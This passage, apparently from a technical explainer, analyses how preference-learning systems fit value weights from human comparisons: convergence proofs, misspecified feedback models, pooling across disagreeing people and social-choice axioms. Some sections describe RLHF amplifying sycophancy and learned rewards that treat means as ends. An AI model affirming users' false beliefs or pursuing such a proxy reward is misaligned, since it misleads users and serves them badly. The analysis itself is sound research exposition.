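Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the error in the weights has three parts. The first falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The second comes from errors in the inferred probabilities, and the third from regularisation, a correction that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons do not directly reduce the last two. Together these are of order √ε, where ε is the bound on the average error in the probabilities, so lowering them tenfold requires probabilities a hundred times as accurate.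 They note that these are parts of an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller.

The theorem also requires earlier errors about the hidden state to fade over time. The condition is (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1, where both κs lie between 0 and 1. κ_P measures how similar the probabilities of the next hidden state are across different current states, and κ_Φ measures how similar the probabilities of the system's observations are across different hidden states. If the hidden state never changes, κ_P is 0 and the left side is at least 1, so the theorem does not apply. A user's goal during a single conversation may be close to this case. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict when the hidden state changes slowly or almost predictably.

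### More steps on the same answers

To find ŵ, a computer usually starts from a guess and repeatedly moves downhill on the loss. Now write xᵢ for the chosen option's scores minus the rejected option's. The gradient of the loss, averaged over n answers, points in the direction of steepest increase and equals

∇L(w) = −(1/n) Σ (1 − σ(w·xᵢ)) xᵢ.

A step against the gradient raises the weights of considerations on which the chosen options did better. Surprising answers count for more. Projected gradient descent also keeps the weights within an allowed set:

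w_(t+1) = Π(w_t − η∇L(w_t)),

where η is the step size and Π moves any point outside the set to the nearest point inside it.

This procedure works because the loss is convex, which means that it has no separate valleys. Its curvature in a direction v is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·xᵢ)², with pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ), and this is never negative. Suppose that the curvature lies between m and M in every direction of length one, with m above zero, and that the allowed set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof then takes four steps:

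1. A step from ŵ leads back to ŵ, because no allowed move from there goes downhill.
2. Projection never moves two points further apart. So |w_(t+1) − ŵ| is at most |w_t − ŵ − η(∇L(w_t) − ∇L(ŵ))|.
3. The difference between the two gradients equals H(w_t − ŵ), where the matrix H is the average curvature along the line from ŵ to w_t. Its eigenvalues lie between m and M. With η = 1/M, those of I − ηH lie between 0 and 1 − m/M, so the distance shrinks at least by the factor 1 − m/M.
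4. Repeating this gives |w_t − ŵ| ≤ (1 − m/M)^t |w_0 − ŵ|.

For the same twenty comparisons, with weights allowed between 0 and 4, M is 0.125, m is about 0.0088 and the step size is 8. By the theorem, the distance to ŵ falls by a factor of 100 within 63 steps. Starting from (0, 0), this reduction takes eight steps, which reach about (2.179, 1.386).

At that point the weights are 0.02 from ŵ, while ŵ is still 0.89 from the evaluator's weights, so further steps would gain little. Zhu and colleagues note that their argument for the estimation bound also works for an approximate minimiser, with an extra term for how far the loss remains above its minimum.

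If Σ has a null direction, m is zero, so the factor 1 − m/M equals 1 and guarantees no progress. The loss still approaches its minimum, exceeding it by at most |w_0 − ŵ|²/(2ηt) after t steps, but the weights reached depend on the starting point.

### Updates after each answer

A system in use may update its weights after every answer instead of collecting a set first. It then uses the gradient for that answer alone:

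w_(t+1) = w_t + η_t(1 − σ(w_t·x_t)) x_t.

An update based on a single answer can move the weights in the wrong direction, but the average update moves them in a direction that lowers the expected loss. If every answer is new and the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model, the expected loss is smallest at w*. More steps then also mean more answers, and the weights can approach w*. If the system instead draws answers at random from a fixed store, the weights approach ŵ.

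Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave conditions for such noisy updates to converge in 1951. A common modern version has four:

- The step sizes η_t add up to infinity.
- The squares of the step sizes add up to a finite number.
- Given everything that has happened so far, the noise averages to zero, and its variance stays below a fixed limit.
- The average update points at least partly towards the target, and this pull fades only near the target.

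Step sizes of 1/t satisfy both conditions on their sums, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the squares of its terms add up to about 1.64. Step sizes of 1/t² shrink too quickly. If each x_t has length 1, every update is shorter than η_t, so the weights move less than 1.64 in total and cannot get from (0, 0) to (3, 1).

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and tends to fall. Write u for the target and take V_t = |w_t − u|², the squared distance to it. If g_t is the noisy gradient, then

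V_(t+1) = V_t − 2η_t g_t·(w_t − u) + η_t²|g_t|².

The middle term reduces V on average because the average update points towards the target. The last term increases V by at most η_t²S² on average, where S² is an upper bound on the mean of |g_t|². The squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the total of these average increases is also finite, and V_t converges by a standard theorem about random sequences.

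That value must be zero. If the weights stayed away from the target, each middle term would be at least some fixed multiple of η_t. The step sizes add up to infinity, so the reductions would too, and V would become negative, which is impossible for a squared distance.

With a constant step size η, the increases in V never shrink to zero. If the curvature is at least m, each update on average multiplies V by at most 1 − 2ηm and adds at most η²S². These effects balance when V is about ηS²/(2m), so the weights end up moving around within a neighbourhood of the target. A smaller step shrinks this neighbourhood but slows the approach. Designers may still prefer a constant step because it lets the weights follow a moving target.

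### A claim that relies on Robbins–Monro

Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, describe a system that recommends repairs in data centre networks. Engineers approve its recommendations or override them. The system keeps a score R between 0 and 1 for each kind of situation, so it does not learn weights on considerations, but the update is a simple case of the same method:

R ← R + η(y − R),

where y is 1 for an approval, 0 for an override and 0.5 for neutral feedback. Gaikwad and Doke claim that R converges to the average of y and that the "alignment loss" |y − R| goes to zero. They call this a standard Robbins–Monro setup, give a short proof sketch and leave convergence rates to future work.

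The paper's assumptions allow a learning rate η that is "fixed or decays slowly", but a fixed rate violates the condition that the squared learning rates have a finite sum. Suppose engineers approve a recommendation 70% of the time. With a fixed rate, R keeps fluctuating around 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.105 for η = 0.1 and about 0.032 for η = 0.01. If η is 1/t, R is the average of all the labels so far and converges to 0.7.

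The claim about the loss fails even then. At R = 0.7, the loss is 0.3 after an approval and 0.7 after an override, so the average loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The average can go to zero only if engineers almost always give the same label in the same situation, but the theorem allows lasting noise. The update also doesn't minimise this loss, since a score of R = 1 would have an average loss of only 0.3.

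In simulations, the alignment loss fell consistently when the system learned from overrides. That shows improvement, but a loss falling towards 0.42 looks much the same at first as one falling towards zero. The paper's next theorem, about whether the system can monitor its own alignment, assumes that this loss goes to zero, which the simulations don't establish.

### Weights that sum to one

When the weights must be positive and sum to one, the system can multiply each weight by a factor instead of adding to it:

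wᵢ ← wᵢ·exp(−ηgᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ·exp(−ηgⱼ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i. Dividing by the sum keeps the total at one, so no projection is necessary.

For example, suppose the weights start equal at (0.5, 0.5), with a temperature of 0.25 and η = 0.1. The evaluator prefers reply A to reply C, which is 0.6 worse on harm avoided and 0.8 better on autonomy. The model gave this preference a probability of 0.40, and the gradient is about (−1.44, 1.92). The update multiplies the weights by 1.155 and 0.826, and dividing them by their new total gives about (0.583, 0.417).

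The Lyapunov function here is the relative entropy Σ uᵢ log(uᵢ/wᵢ), which is zero only when w equals the target u. If no gᵢ is larger than G in size, one update changes it by at most −ηg·(w − u) + η²G²/2. This has the same form as before, with a reduction from the pull towards the target and an increase proportional to η². If the weights start out equal, the relative entropy is at most log d. Adding up T updates on a convex loss then shows that the average loss exceeds the minimum by at most

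(log d)/(ηT) + ηG²/2.

With the best choice of η, this bound is G√(2 log d / T). The corresponding bound for projected gradient descent is G√(d/T), so multiplicative updates have the better guarantee when there are many considerations. For 19 considerations, √(2 log d) is 2.4 and √d is 4.4, and for 1,000 they are 3.7 and 31.6. But multiplying a weight of zero leaves it at zero, so every consideration has to start with a positive weight.

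### Weights that grow without limit

The proof for projected gradient descent assumes that a minimiser exists, but there may not be one if the weights have no upper limit. Suppose an evaluator always picks the safer of two replies that differ by one point on harm avoided. The average loss is log(1 + exp(−w₁)), which falls towards zero as w₁ grows but never reaches it. With a step size of 1, gradient descent from zero gives a weight of about 4.6 after 100 steps, 9.2 after 10,000 and 13.8 after a million.

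The same thing happens whenever some weight vector reproduces every answer, because making that vector longer always lowers the loss. This can occur even if the evaluator isn't always consistent. In the example with twenty comparisons, an evaluator with weights (3, 1) who follows the Bradley–Terry model has a 62% chance of picking the safer reply all ten times. It takes 95 such comparisons to bring that chance below 1%.

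The weights keep growing while their direction converges, possibly to the wrong one. Suppose an evaluator who never errs has a weight of 3 on harm avoided and 1 on autonomy, and so prefers climbing reply A to B and B to C. A scores 0.3 higher than B on harm avoided and 0.6 lower on autonomy. B scores 0.3 higher than C on harm avoided and 0.2 lower on autonomy. If the system allows negative weights, gradient descent converges to the direction (3, −2), which reproduces both preferences but gives autonomy a negative weight.

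As the weights grow in the direction (3, −2), the lead of A over B grows faster than the lead of B over C. The gradient from each answer shrinks exponentially with its lead, so the updates from the first answer add up to a finite total. The total from the second grows without limit, and its updates all point along the score difference (0.3, −0.2).

The learned system agrees with every answer but gives respect for autonomy a negative weight. If a fourth reply scored 0.9 on both considerations, the evaluator would prefer it to A, which scores 0.9 and 0.2, but the system would choose A. Requiring the weights to be non-negative would only move the final direction to (1, 0), which ignores autonomy.

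Designers can stop the growth by limiting the weights, as B does in the lemma, or by penalizing large weights. The limit or penalty then determines how large the weights become. If the evaluator picks the safer reply ten times out of ten and the designers add (λ/2)w₁² to the total loss, the same ten answers give a final w₁ of 1.63 for λ = 1, 3.36 for λ = 0.1 and 5.25 for λ = 0.01.

### Losses that are not convex

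Some models have losses with several local minima. For these, gradient descent is guaranteed only to reach a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. If the curvature is at most M in size, each update with step size 1/M lowers the loss by at least |∇L|²/(2M). The loss starts at L(w_0) and cannot fall below zero, so |∇L|² is at most 2M·L(w_0)/T in at least one of T steps. But the gradient can also be small near a poor local minimum, or near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

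Mixtures are one source of this problem. Suppose that half of a population has weights (3, 1) and half has (1, 3), and the system learns a weight vector for each group without knowing who belongs to which. Swapping the two vectors gives an equally good fit. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between these two solutions, where both groups have weights (2, 2), would fit at least as well. But it fits worse, because one shared vector cannot explain why people in the first group prefer reply A to C 73% of the time and those in the second 14%.

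If the system starts with the same weights for two groups of equal size, it can never separate them, because both weight vectors receive the same gradient at every step. It converges to the best single compromise, which is a stationary point. The system of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also has one weight vector per group, so swapping the groups leaves its fit unchanged.

Convergence theorems for problems of this kind usually require a good starting point. Zolnouri and Cayci estimate their model of hidden facts with a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring the hidden facts and improving the model. They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the starting point, which another method has to supply, is close enough to the true model. Some error remains because the number of observations is finite. If the factor is one half, ten rounds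 reduce the initial error about a thousandfold but do not reduce this remainder.

Zhu and colleagues keep the loss convex by fixing φ, but InstructGPT's developers could also train the neural network layers that produce φ, in which case the reward is no longer a weighted sum of fixed scores. For non-linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters still minimise the expected loss. But their error bound has an additional term, which depends on how strongly the reward curves as the parameters change, and this term does not shrink as comparisons accumulate. They leave open how to prove a bound that goes to zero. Their theorem also concerns the exact minimiser of the loss, which gradient descent on a neural network may never find.

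## What the weights converge to when the feedback model is wrong

If the evaluator does not follow the feedback model, the fitted weights still converge as the number of answers grows, but to the pseudo-true weights instead of the evaluator's.

### The best fit within a wrong model

Take a question in which the two options differ by x, and let p be the share of answers that prefer the first option, whatever the reason. The Bradley–Terry model with weights w predicts the share q = σ(w·x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the predictions are from the truth:

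D(w) = average over the questions of [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

D(w) is zero if every predicted share is exactly right, and positive otherwise. As answers accumulate, the fitting loss per answer approaches D(w) plus a term that does not depend on w. The weights that minimise the loss therefore approach the weights that minimise D, which are called the pseudo-true weights.

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the values that minimise this divergence, and Halbert White developed the theory for maximum-likelihood estimates in 1982. White warned that such an estimate "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest" (quoted in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026).

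Suppose the evaluator with weights (3, 1) follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that one answer in ten is reversed at random. As before, the two replies in each question differ by a full point on a single consideration. The share of answers favouring the safer reply falls from 95.3% to 0.9 × 95.3% + 0.1 × 4.7% = 86.2%, and the share favouring the more autonomy-respecting reply falls from 73.1% to 68.5%. The fitted weights converge to ln(0.862/0.138) ≈ 1.83 and ln(0.685/0.315) ≈ 0.78.

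Both weights shrink, but the larger one shrinks more, because a few percentage points near 95% correspond to a large difference in score. The ratio between them falls from 3 to 2.36, which can change decisions. Suppose a new reply scores 0.3 higher than the current one on harm avoided and 0.8 lower on autonomy. The new reply is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 better under the evaluator's weights, so the system should accept it, but the system rejects it because it is 0.07 worse under the pseudo-true weights.

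With more data, the estimate looks more certain but is still wrong. With 20 comparisons on harm avoided, a typical 95% interval for that weight runs from 0.56 to 3.10, which includes the evaluator's weight of 3. With 1,000 comparisons it runs from 1.65 to 2.01, which excludes it. White's "sandwich" formula, which many researchers use for standard errors when they distrust their model, corrects the width of such an interval but not its centre.

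Checking the fit would not reveal the problem either. With weights of 1.83 and 0.78, the Bradley–Terry model predicts shares of 86.2% and 68.5%. These are exactly the shares the evaluator produces, so the divergence is zero even though the weights are wrong.

### Why the questions matter

The evaluator's weights are the same whatever the system asks, but the pseudo-true weights are not. With the same evaluator and the same 10% of flipped answers, the limit depends on how much the replies in each question differ:

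| Difference in each question | Pseudo-true weights | Ratio | The new reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | (1.83, 0.78) | 2.36 | rejected |
| 0.5 points | (2.24, 0.79) | 2.82 | accepted |
| 0.25 points | (2.36, 0.80) | 2.96 | accepted |

Random flips distort the ratio less when the replies are close, because the logistic function is nearly straight for small differences. But close comparisons carry less information, so estimating the weight on harm avoided equally precisely takes about eight times as many answers when the replies differ by 0.25 points as when they differ by a full point.

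If the questions vary in size, no single weight matches all the shares, and the fit favours the common questions. The weight on harm avoided settles at 1.95 if half the questions differ by one point and half by 0.5, and at 2.16 if nine in ten differ by 0.5. Andrews and colleagues describe the same effect in a logistic regression, where weighting by frequency makes the fit favour the inputs most common in the population.

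Mixed questions do have the advantage of showing that the model is wrong. Full-point questions alone give a weight of 1.83 and half-point questions alone give 2.24, but a correct model would give the same weight for both. The designers could then add a flip rate ε to the model, making the predicted share ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(w·x). The two sizes of question are enough to determine both the flip rate and the weight.

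That repair works only if the designers can guess the form of the error. Andrews and colleagues study what to do when no such guess is possible. They consider a Bayesian decision-maker who knows the exact distribution of the data and uses a model whose equations are linear in the unknown parameters. Bradley–Terry comparisons fit this description because the log-odds of each answer are a weighted sum. Acting on the pseudo-true value is justified only if the decision-maker believes the model's error is negligible, and small changes to that belief remove the justification.

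One proposal is to use wider intervals, centred on the pseudo-true value, with a width that grows with the misfit between the data and the best-fitting model. On average, under a whole class of prior beliefs, these intervals cover the true parameter at the stated rate, and the method assumes no limit on how wrong the model is. But because the width depends on the misfit, the method needs more kinds of question than there are weights. With only full-point questions, the misfit is zero and gives no basis for setting the width.

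### How much a wrong model of the person matters

Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward function becomes wrong. They also guarantee finding the best policies when people take the best actions most often. This guarantee might seem to cover randomly flipped answers, since an evaluator who flips one answer in ten still picks the better reply more than half the time.

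However, the result allows the reward function to give every action its own value, so the learner can match each observed choice separately. A weighted sum has only one number per consideration, so it must extrapolate from some questions to others. If the system had asked about the new reply directly, the evaluator would have preferred it 52% of the time, and a separate score for that reply would have ranked it higher. Because the weights were fitted to other questions, they ranked the two replies in the wrong order.

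A feedback model can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman and colleagues (2020), cited by Skalse and Abate, found that this mistake can be catastrophic in some cases. Suppose the evaluator chooses climbing reply B when only B and C are available, but the learner's feedback model includes A as an option too. The learner will treat the choice as evidence that B beats A, which is true only if the weight on harm avoided is less than twice the weight on autonomy.

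Designers will never have a perfect model of people, so they need to know whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

In tasks with a continuous range of actions, a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who deviates from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and under every reward function, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameter values.

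In one of their examples, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more reward. A learner that sees one action, 0.9, infers that θ is near 1. But people with θ below 0.001 might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour, but it makes seeing 0.9 overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001.

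Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data happen to fall. The construction also needs continuous actions. A comparison has only two possible answers, so a large change in the probability of one of them cannot be confined to a tiny interval.

Suppose that the logarithm of each answer's probability curves downwards, as the parameters change, by at least some constant c. Then the expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction at the true parameters. A more accurate model therefore gives a tighter bound on the error.

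Suppose there are unlimited answers and the expected loss has curvature of at least c. The loss at the true parameters then exceeds its minimum by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true parameters and the minimiser. This excess is at most the divergence at the true parameters, because the divergence at the minimiser is not negative.

In the example with random flips and full-point questions, the divergence for the weight on harm avoided is 0.061 at the evaluator's weight of 3. If the weight can lie between 0 and 4, c is about 0.0177, so the squared error is at most 6.9. The actual squared error is (3 − 1.83)² ≈ 1.36. The bound holds but is loose, since it allows an error of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4.

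The curvature assumption is also stronger than it looks, because Hong and colleagues apply it to the person's real behaviour as well as to the model. Random flips violate the assumption about behaviour, since the probability of choosing the worse answer levels off at 10% however large the weight becomes. The short argument still holds because it requires only the model's curvature. With several weights, it also requires a covariance matrix with no null direction.

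The guarantee can be very weak for particular biases. If people misjudge how actions lead to outcomes, the theorem limits the divergence to 2|A|RΔ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest possible reward, γ the discount factor and Δ the error in the probabilities. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 gives a limit of 80. Flipping one answer in ten produced a divergence of 0.061.

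The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In small grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who misjudged their engine power or were still learning. When the model of the person had small errors, the inferred reward did too. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the reward fell. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also improved the model by mixing in the policy it was supposed to predict, which designers can't do unless they already have an accurate model of people.

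### Errors that point in one direction

Random flips pull all the weights towards zero, but a systematic bias can raise one of them. Suppose the evaluator with weights (3, 1) adds 0.6 to the total of any reply that agrees with the climber's plan. If the reply that respects autonomy more is always the one that agrees, the learner can't separate agreement from autonomy, and the weight on autonomy settles at 1.6 instead of 1. The system then shows the climber reply B, which totals 3.08 to A's 3.02, even though A scores higher under the evaluator's weights.

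*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a bias of this kind in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's comparisons and then trains a language model to score highly on it. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. In its idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that half of a model's replies agree with a false belief, and that all replies earn the same reward except that agreeing adds 0.6. Training raises the share of agreeing replies to 65% with β = 1 and to 95% with β = 5.

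A small bias in the weights can thus cause a large bias in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that learned rewards favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts.

### Means treated as ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

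Suppose people judge a short segment of behaviour by the rewards in it plus the value of the situation it ends in, meaning the rewards they expect from then on. The learner makes the usual assumption that only the rewards in the segment count. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same starting point, and they link all the situations directly or indirectly, the learned reward converges to the value plus a constant as the number of answers grows without limit. The learner therefore mistakes what a situation leads to for what it is worth in itself. With longer segments, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

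Their main example has three states, which can be pictured as a climber's routine. The climber waits at home for good weather, earning 0 a day. When it comes, he walks to the foot of the mountain, for a reward of -1. The next day he can reach the summit, for a large reward, and then he goes home to wait again. Suppose good weather arrives on one day in a hundred and the summit's reward is 100. Each cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a day.

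The value of being at the foot of the mountain is about 97 relative to waiting at home, because the summit is a day away. A system that treats this value as a reward will keep the climber there forever, since staying earns 97 a day by the learned reward. By the true reward he loses 1 a day, which is the worst possible result. Even if the learned reward is only 3% value and 97% true reward, staying at the foot of the mountain earns 1.9 a day by the learned reward, compared with 1.0 for going on to the summit. Staying scores higher once value makes up just over 2% of the learned reward.

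Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to two features of the example: the rewarding state cannot be visited often, and the state that leads to it is unpleasant but easy to stay in. They expect more complex environments to share these features, but their theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and they concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The example still shows that a small error in a reward can cause severe misalignment, and that fitting the feedback well does not prevent it, because a learned reward equal to the value correctly predicts every answer to the single-step comparisons.

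A system with named considerations can make the same mistake. If an evaluator likes warnings because they prevent accidents, the system will learn a positive weight on warnings and add them even to replies where they don't prevent accidents.

### Methods that do not assume a link function

The link function turns a difference in score into a probability, and the logistic function is one example. A learner can recover some information about the weights without knowing the link. The evaluator with weights (3, 1) is indifferent between two replies if one is 0.3 better on harm avoided and 0.9 worse on autonomy. Random flips change many of the evaluator's answer rates, but they leave this one at 50%. A learner that searched for the point of indifference would therefore find the ratio of 3 without knowing the flip rate or the shape of the link, though it would not find the size of the weights.

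Zhang and Ying (2025) use this idea in a training method, *Sign-SZPO*. It makes a small random change to a policy, produces several pairs of batches of behaviour from the old and new versions, and collects judgments of which batch in each pair is better. If the new version wins the majority vote, the policy moves in the direction of the change; otherwise it moves the opposite way. The method uses only the sign of the difference, so it doesn't have to convert a percentage into a score.

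The proof requires the link to be smooth and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero, and to treat the two options symmetrically. Random flips preserve these properties. Flipping 10% of the answers lowers the slope at zero from 0.25 to 0.20, which increases the part of the error bound that depends on the number of votes by about 12%. Random flips, which made the Bradley–Terry weights converge to the wrong values, only slow this method's convergence.

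The guarantee is limited, though. Halving the part of the bound that comes from the votes takes sixteen times as many votes per step. The evaluator has to judge batches by their average quality, which Zhang and Ying admit is hard for people when the batches are large. The method reaches a nearly stationary policy, which may not be the best, and it produces no weights to inspect. It also doesn't remove an evaluator's bias towards agreeable replies, because the evaluator's answers then depend on something other than the reward.

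### Disagreement and the Borda count

Even if every person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a group of people with different weights usually doesn't. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat disagreement as a form of "hidden context", because an answer depends on who gave it and the learner doesn't see who that was.

They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a separate score u(a) for each option instead of weights on considerations. The reason is visible at the minimum of the loss, where, apart from a small penalty on large scores, the predicted wins of each option equal its actual wins:

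Σ_b σ(u(a) − u(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of people's answers that prefer a to b. The left side grows with u(a), so an option that wins more often gets a higher score.

A model fitted to pooled choices can rank x above y even when y has the higher average utility. Suppose 60% of people favour x over y by 3 points of utility, and 40% favour y by 10. People choose x in 0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−10) ≈ 57.2% of the answers, so the pooled fit puts x ahead by ln(0.572/0.428) ≈ 0.29. But y has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. If the minority favoured y by 100 instead of 10, x's share would hardly change, because these people already choose y almost every time. Comparing averages assumes that a point means the same for everyone.

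Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families. Information about a grant for poor students is a small nuisance to this majority but very valuable to the rest. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the assistant to leave it out.

The ranking of two options can also depend on whether a third is in the data. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies x, y, z and 40% rank them y, z, x, and that nobody makes errors. Reply x wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 60%. Reply y wins 40% of its comparisons with x and all of its comparisons with z, so its Borda count is 70%. The fit ranks y first, although a majority prefers x to both others. Without z in the data, the fit would rank x first.

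A fit to pooled comparisons still ranks the options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. The ranking can be wrong when people disagree more about some options than about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, since an error-free answer shows which option someone prefers but not by how much.

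They propose learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single number, so that the system can at least detect where the feedback conflicts. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies, half of which people had judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. A model that learned a range and judged each reply by the bottom of it did so 13% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, because the same model scored the harmful reply higher 32% of the time when it used the average score.

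### Disagreement about weights

The Borda theorem doesn't apply directly to weights on considerations, since a weighted sum can't give every option its own score, but pooling can fail in an even simpler way. Suppose half of the evaluators have weights (3, 1) and half have (6, 2). They agree on the relative importance of the two considerations, but the second half answer more consistently. With full-point questions on one consideration at a time, the pooled weights settle at about (3.67, 1.42), a ratio of 2.57 instead of 3. The new reply that is 0.3 better on harm avoided and 0.8 worse on autonomy is better overall by 0.1 for the first half and by 0.2 for the second. The pooled weights score it 0.04 worse, so the system rejects it even though every evaluator prefers it.

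Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, provides axioms for judging a combined ranking. Pareto optimality requires that an option everyone prefers to another also ranks above it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the combined ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some available ranking does. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms when the result has to be a weighted sum of fixed features.

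Other ways of choosing the weights do better. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues adapted an existing voting rule to weighted sums to regain the guarantees. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that learns a weighted sum but violates the two standards less often than the Bradley–Terry fit, on both artificial and real preferences. Satisfying an axiom rules out certain mistakes, but it doesn't show that the combined ranking is morally right.

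### How much value pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss of utility as a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a number β multiplies the utilities.

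Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person answers only one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. At β = 5, a person chooses the better option 99.3% of the time when the two options differ in utility as much as possible.

The proof uses a case in which comparisons can't distinguish a valuable option from much less valuable ones. Suppose β = 5 and about 20% of people assign a utility of 1 to option *a* and 0 to every other option. The remaining 80% assign 0 to *a* and 0.1 to every other option. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so *a* wins half of its comparisons with each other option. The other options also tie with one another. The answers therefore don't show which option is *a*, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

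RLHF has a weaker guarantee than the best possible one. When RLHF is free to choose any option, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 for β = 5. In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

The cause is again the choice of questions. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular option c that the trained model can hardly ever produce, so in practice it chooses between a and b. Suppose also that β = 5, that 97% of people have utilities of 0.2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, and that the other 3% have utilities of 1 for b and 0 for a and c. Option b beats c in 3.6% of comparisons and a beats c in 3.2%, so the fit ranks b above a, even though the average utility is 0.19 for a and 0.03 for b. People would choose a over b 71% of the time, but the system rarely asks them to compare the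 two.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy the developers allow. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, whichever pairs people compare. The method achieves this by not using a single reward function, so it has no weights either.

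These are worst cases, and RLHF may perform much better on real populations. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a later paper on distortion whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Separate weights for each group

A system that records who gave each answer can avoid much of the pooling. Suppose again that half of a population has weights (3, 1) and half has (1, 3). With full-point questions, the pooled weights settle at about (1.67, 1.67), and the system shows everyone climbing reply B, which scores 0.3 below each group's preferred reply under that group's own weights. With separate weights, each group gets the reply it prefers.

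The system must first work out which group each person belongs to. A choice between A and C is a good test because the two groups answer it differently. If the system asks each person five such questions and goes by the majority answer, it places 88% of the first group and 98% of the second correctly. A person placed in the wrong group gets weights that fit them worse than the pooled weights would. With only one answer per person and no other information, the system can't sort people this way. The lower bound of Gölz and colleagues applies to that situation.

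Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues collect each agent's overall preferences. Each agent also reports which of two courses of action better serves each value taken separately. The researchers check their assumption that people agree about what the values mean by measuring how often the shared scores match each agent's reports.

They judge a set of groups by how well each agent's group reproduces that agent's preferences, which favours many groups, and by how much the two most similar groups disagree, which favours few. With one group per person there is no misfit from pooling, but each weight vector has to rely on one person's answers. With fewer groups, each group's weights are again a best fit to people whose preferences differ.

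## Robustness to corrupted and strategic feedback

A robustness guarantee bounds the damage that a stated amount of bad feedback can do to the fitted weights or to the value of the choices the system makes with them. Random flips and honest disagreement shift the weights unintentionally, but a robustness theorem must hold even when someone designs the feedback to do damage.

Such theorems limit the interference in different ways:

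- A corrupted fraction means that an adversary controls a fixed share of the answers, however many there are.
- A total corruption budget means that an adversary controls a fixed number of answers over the whole run.
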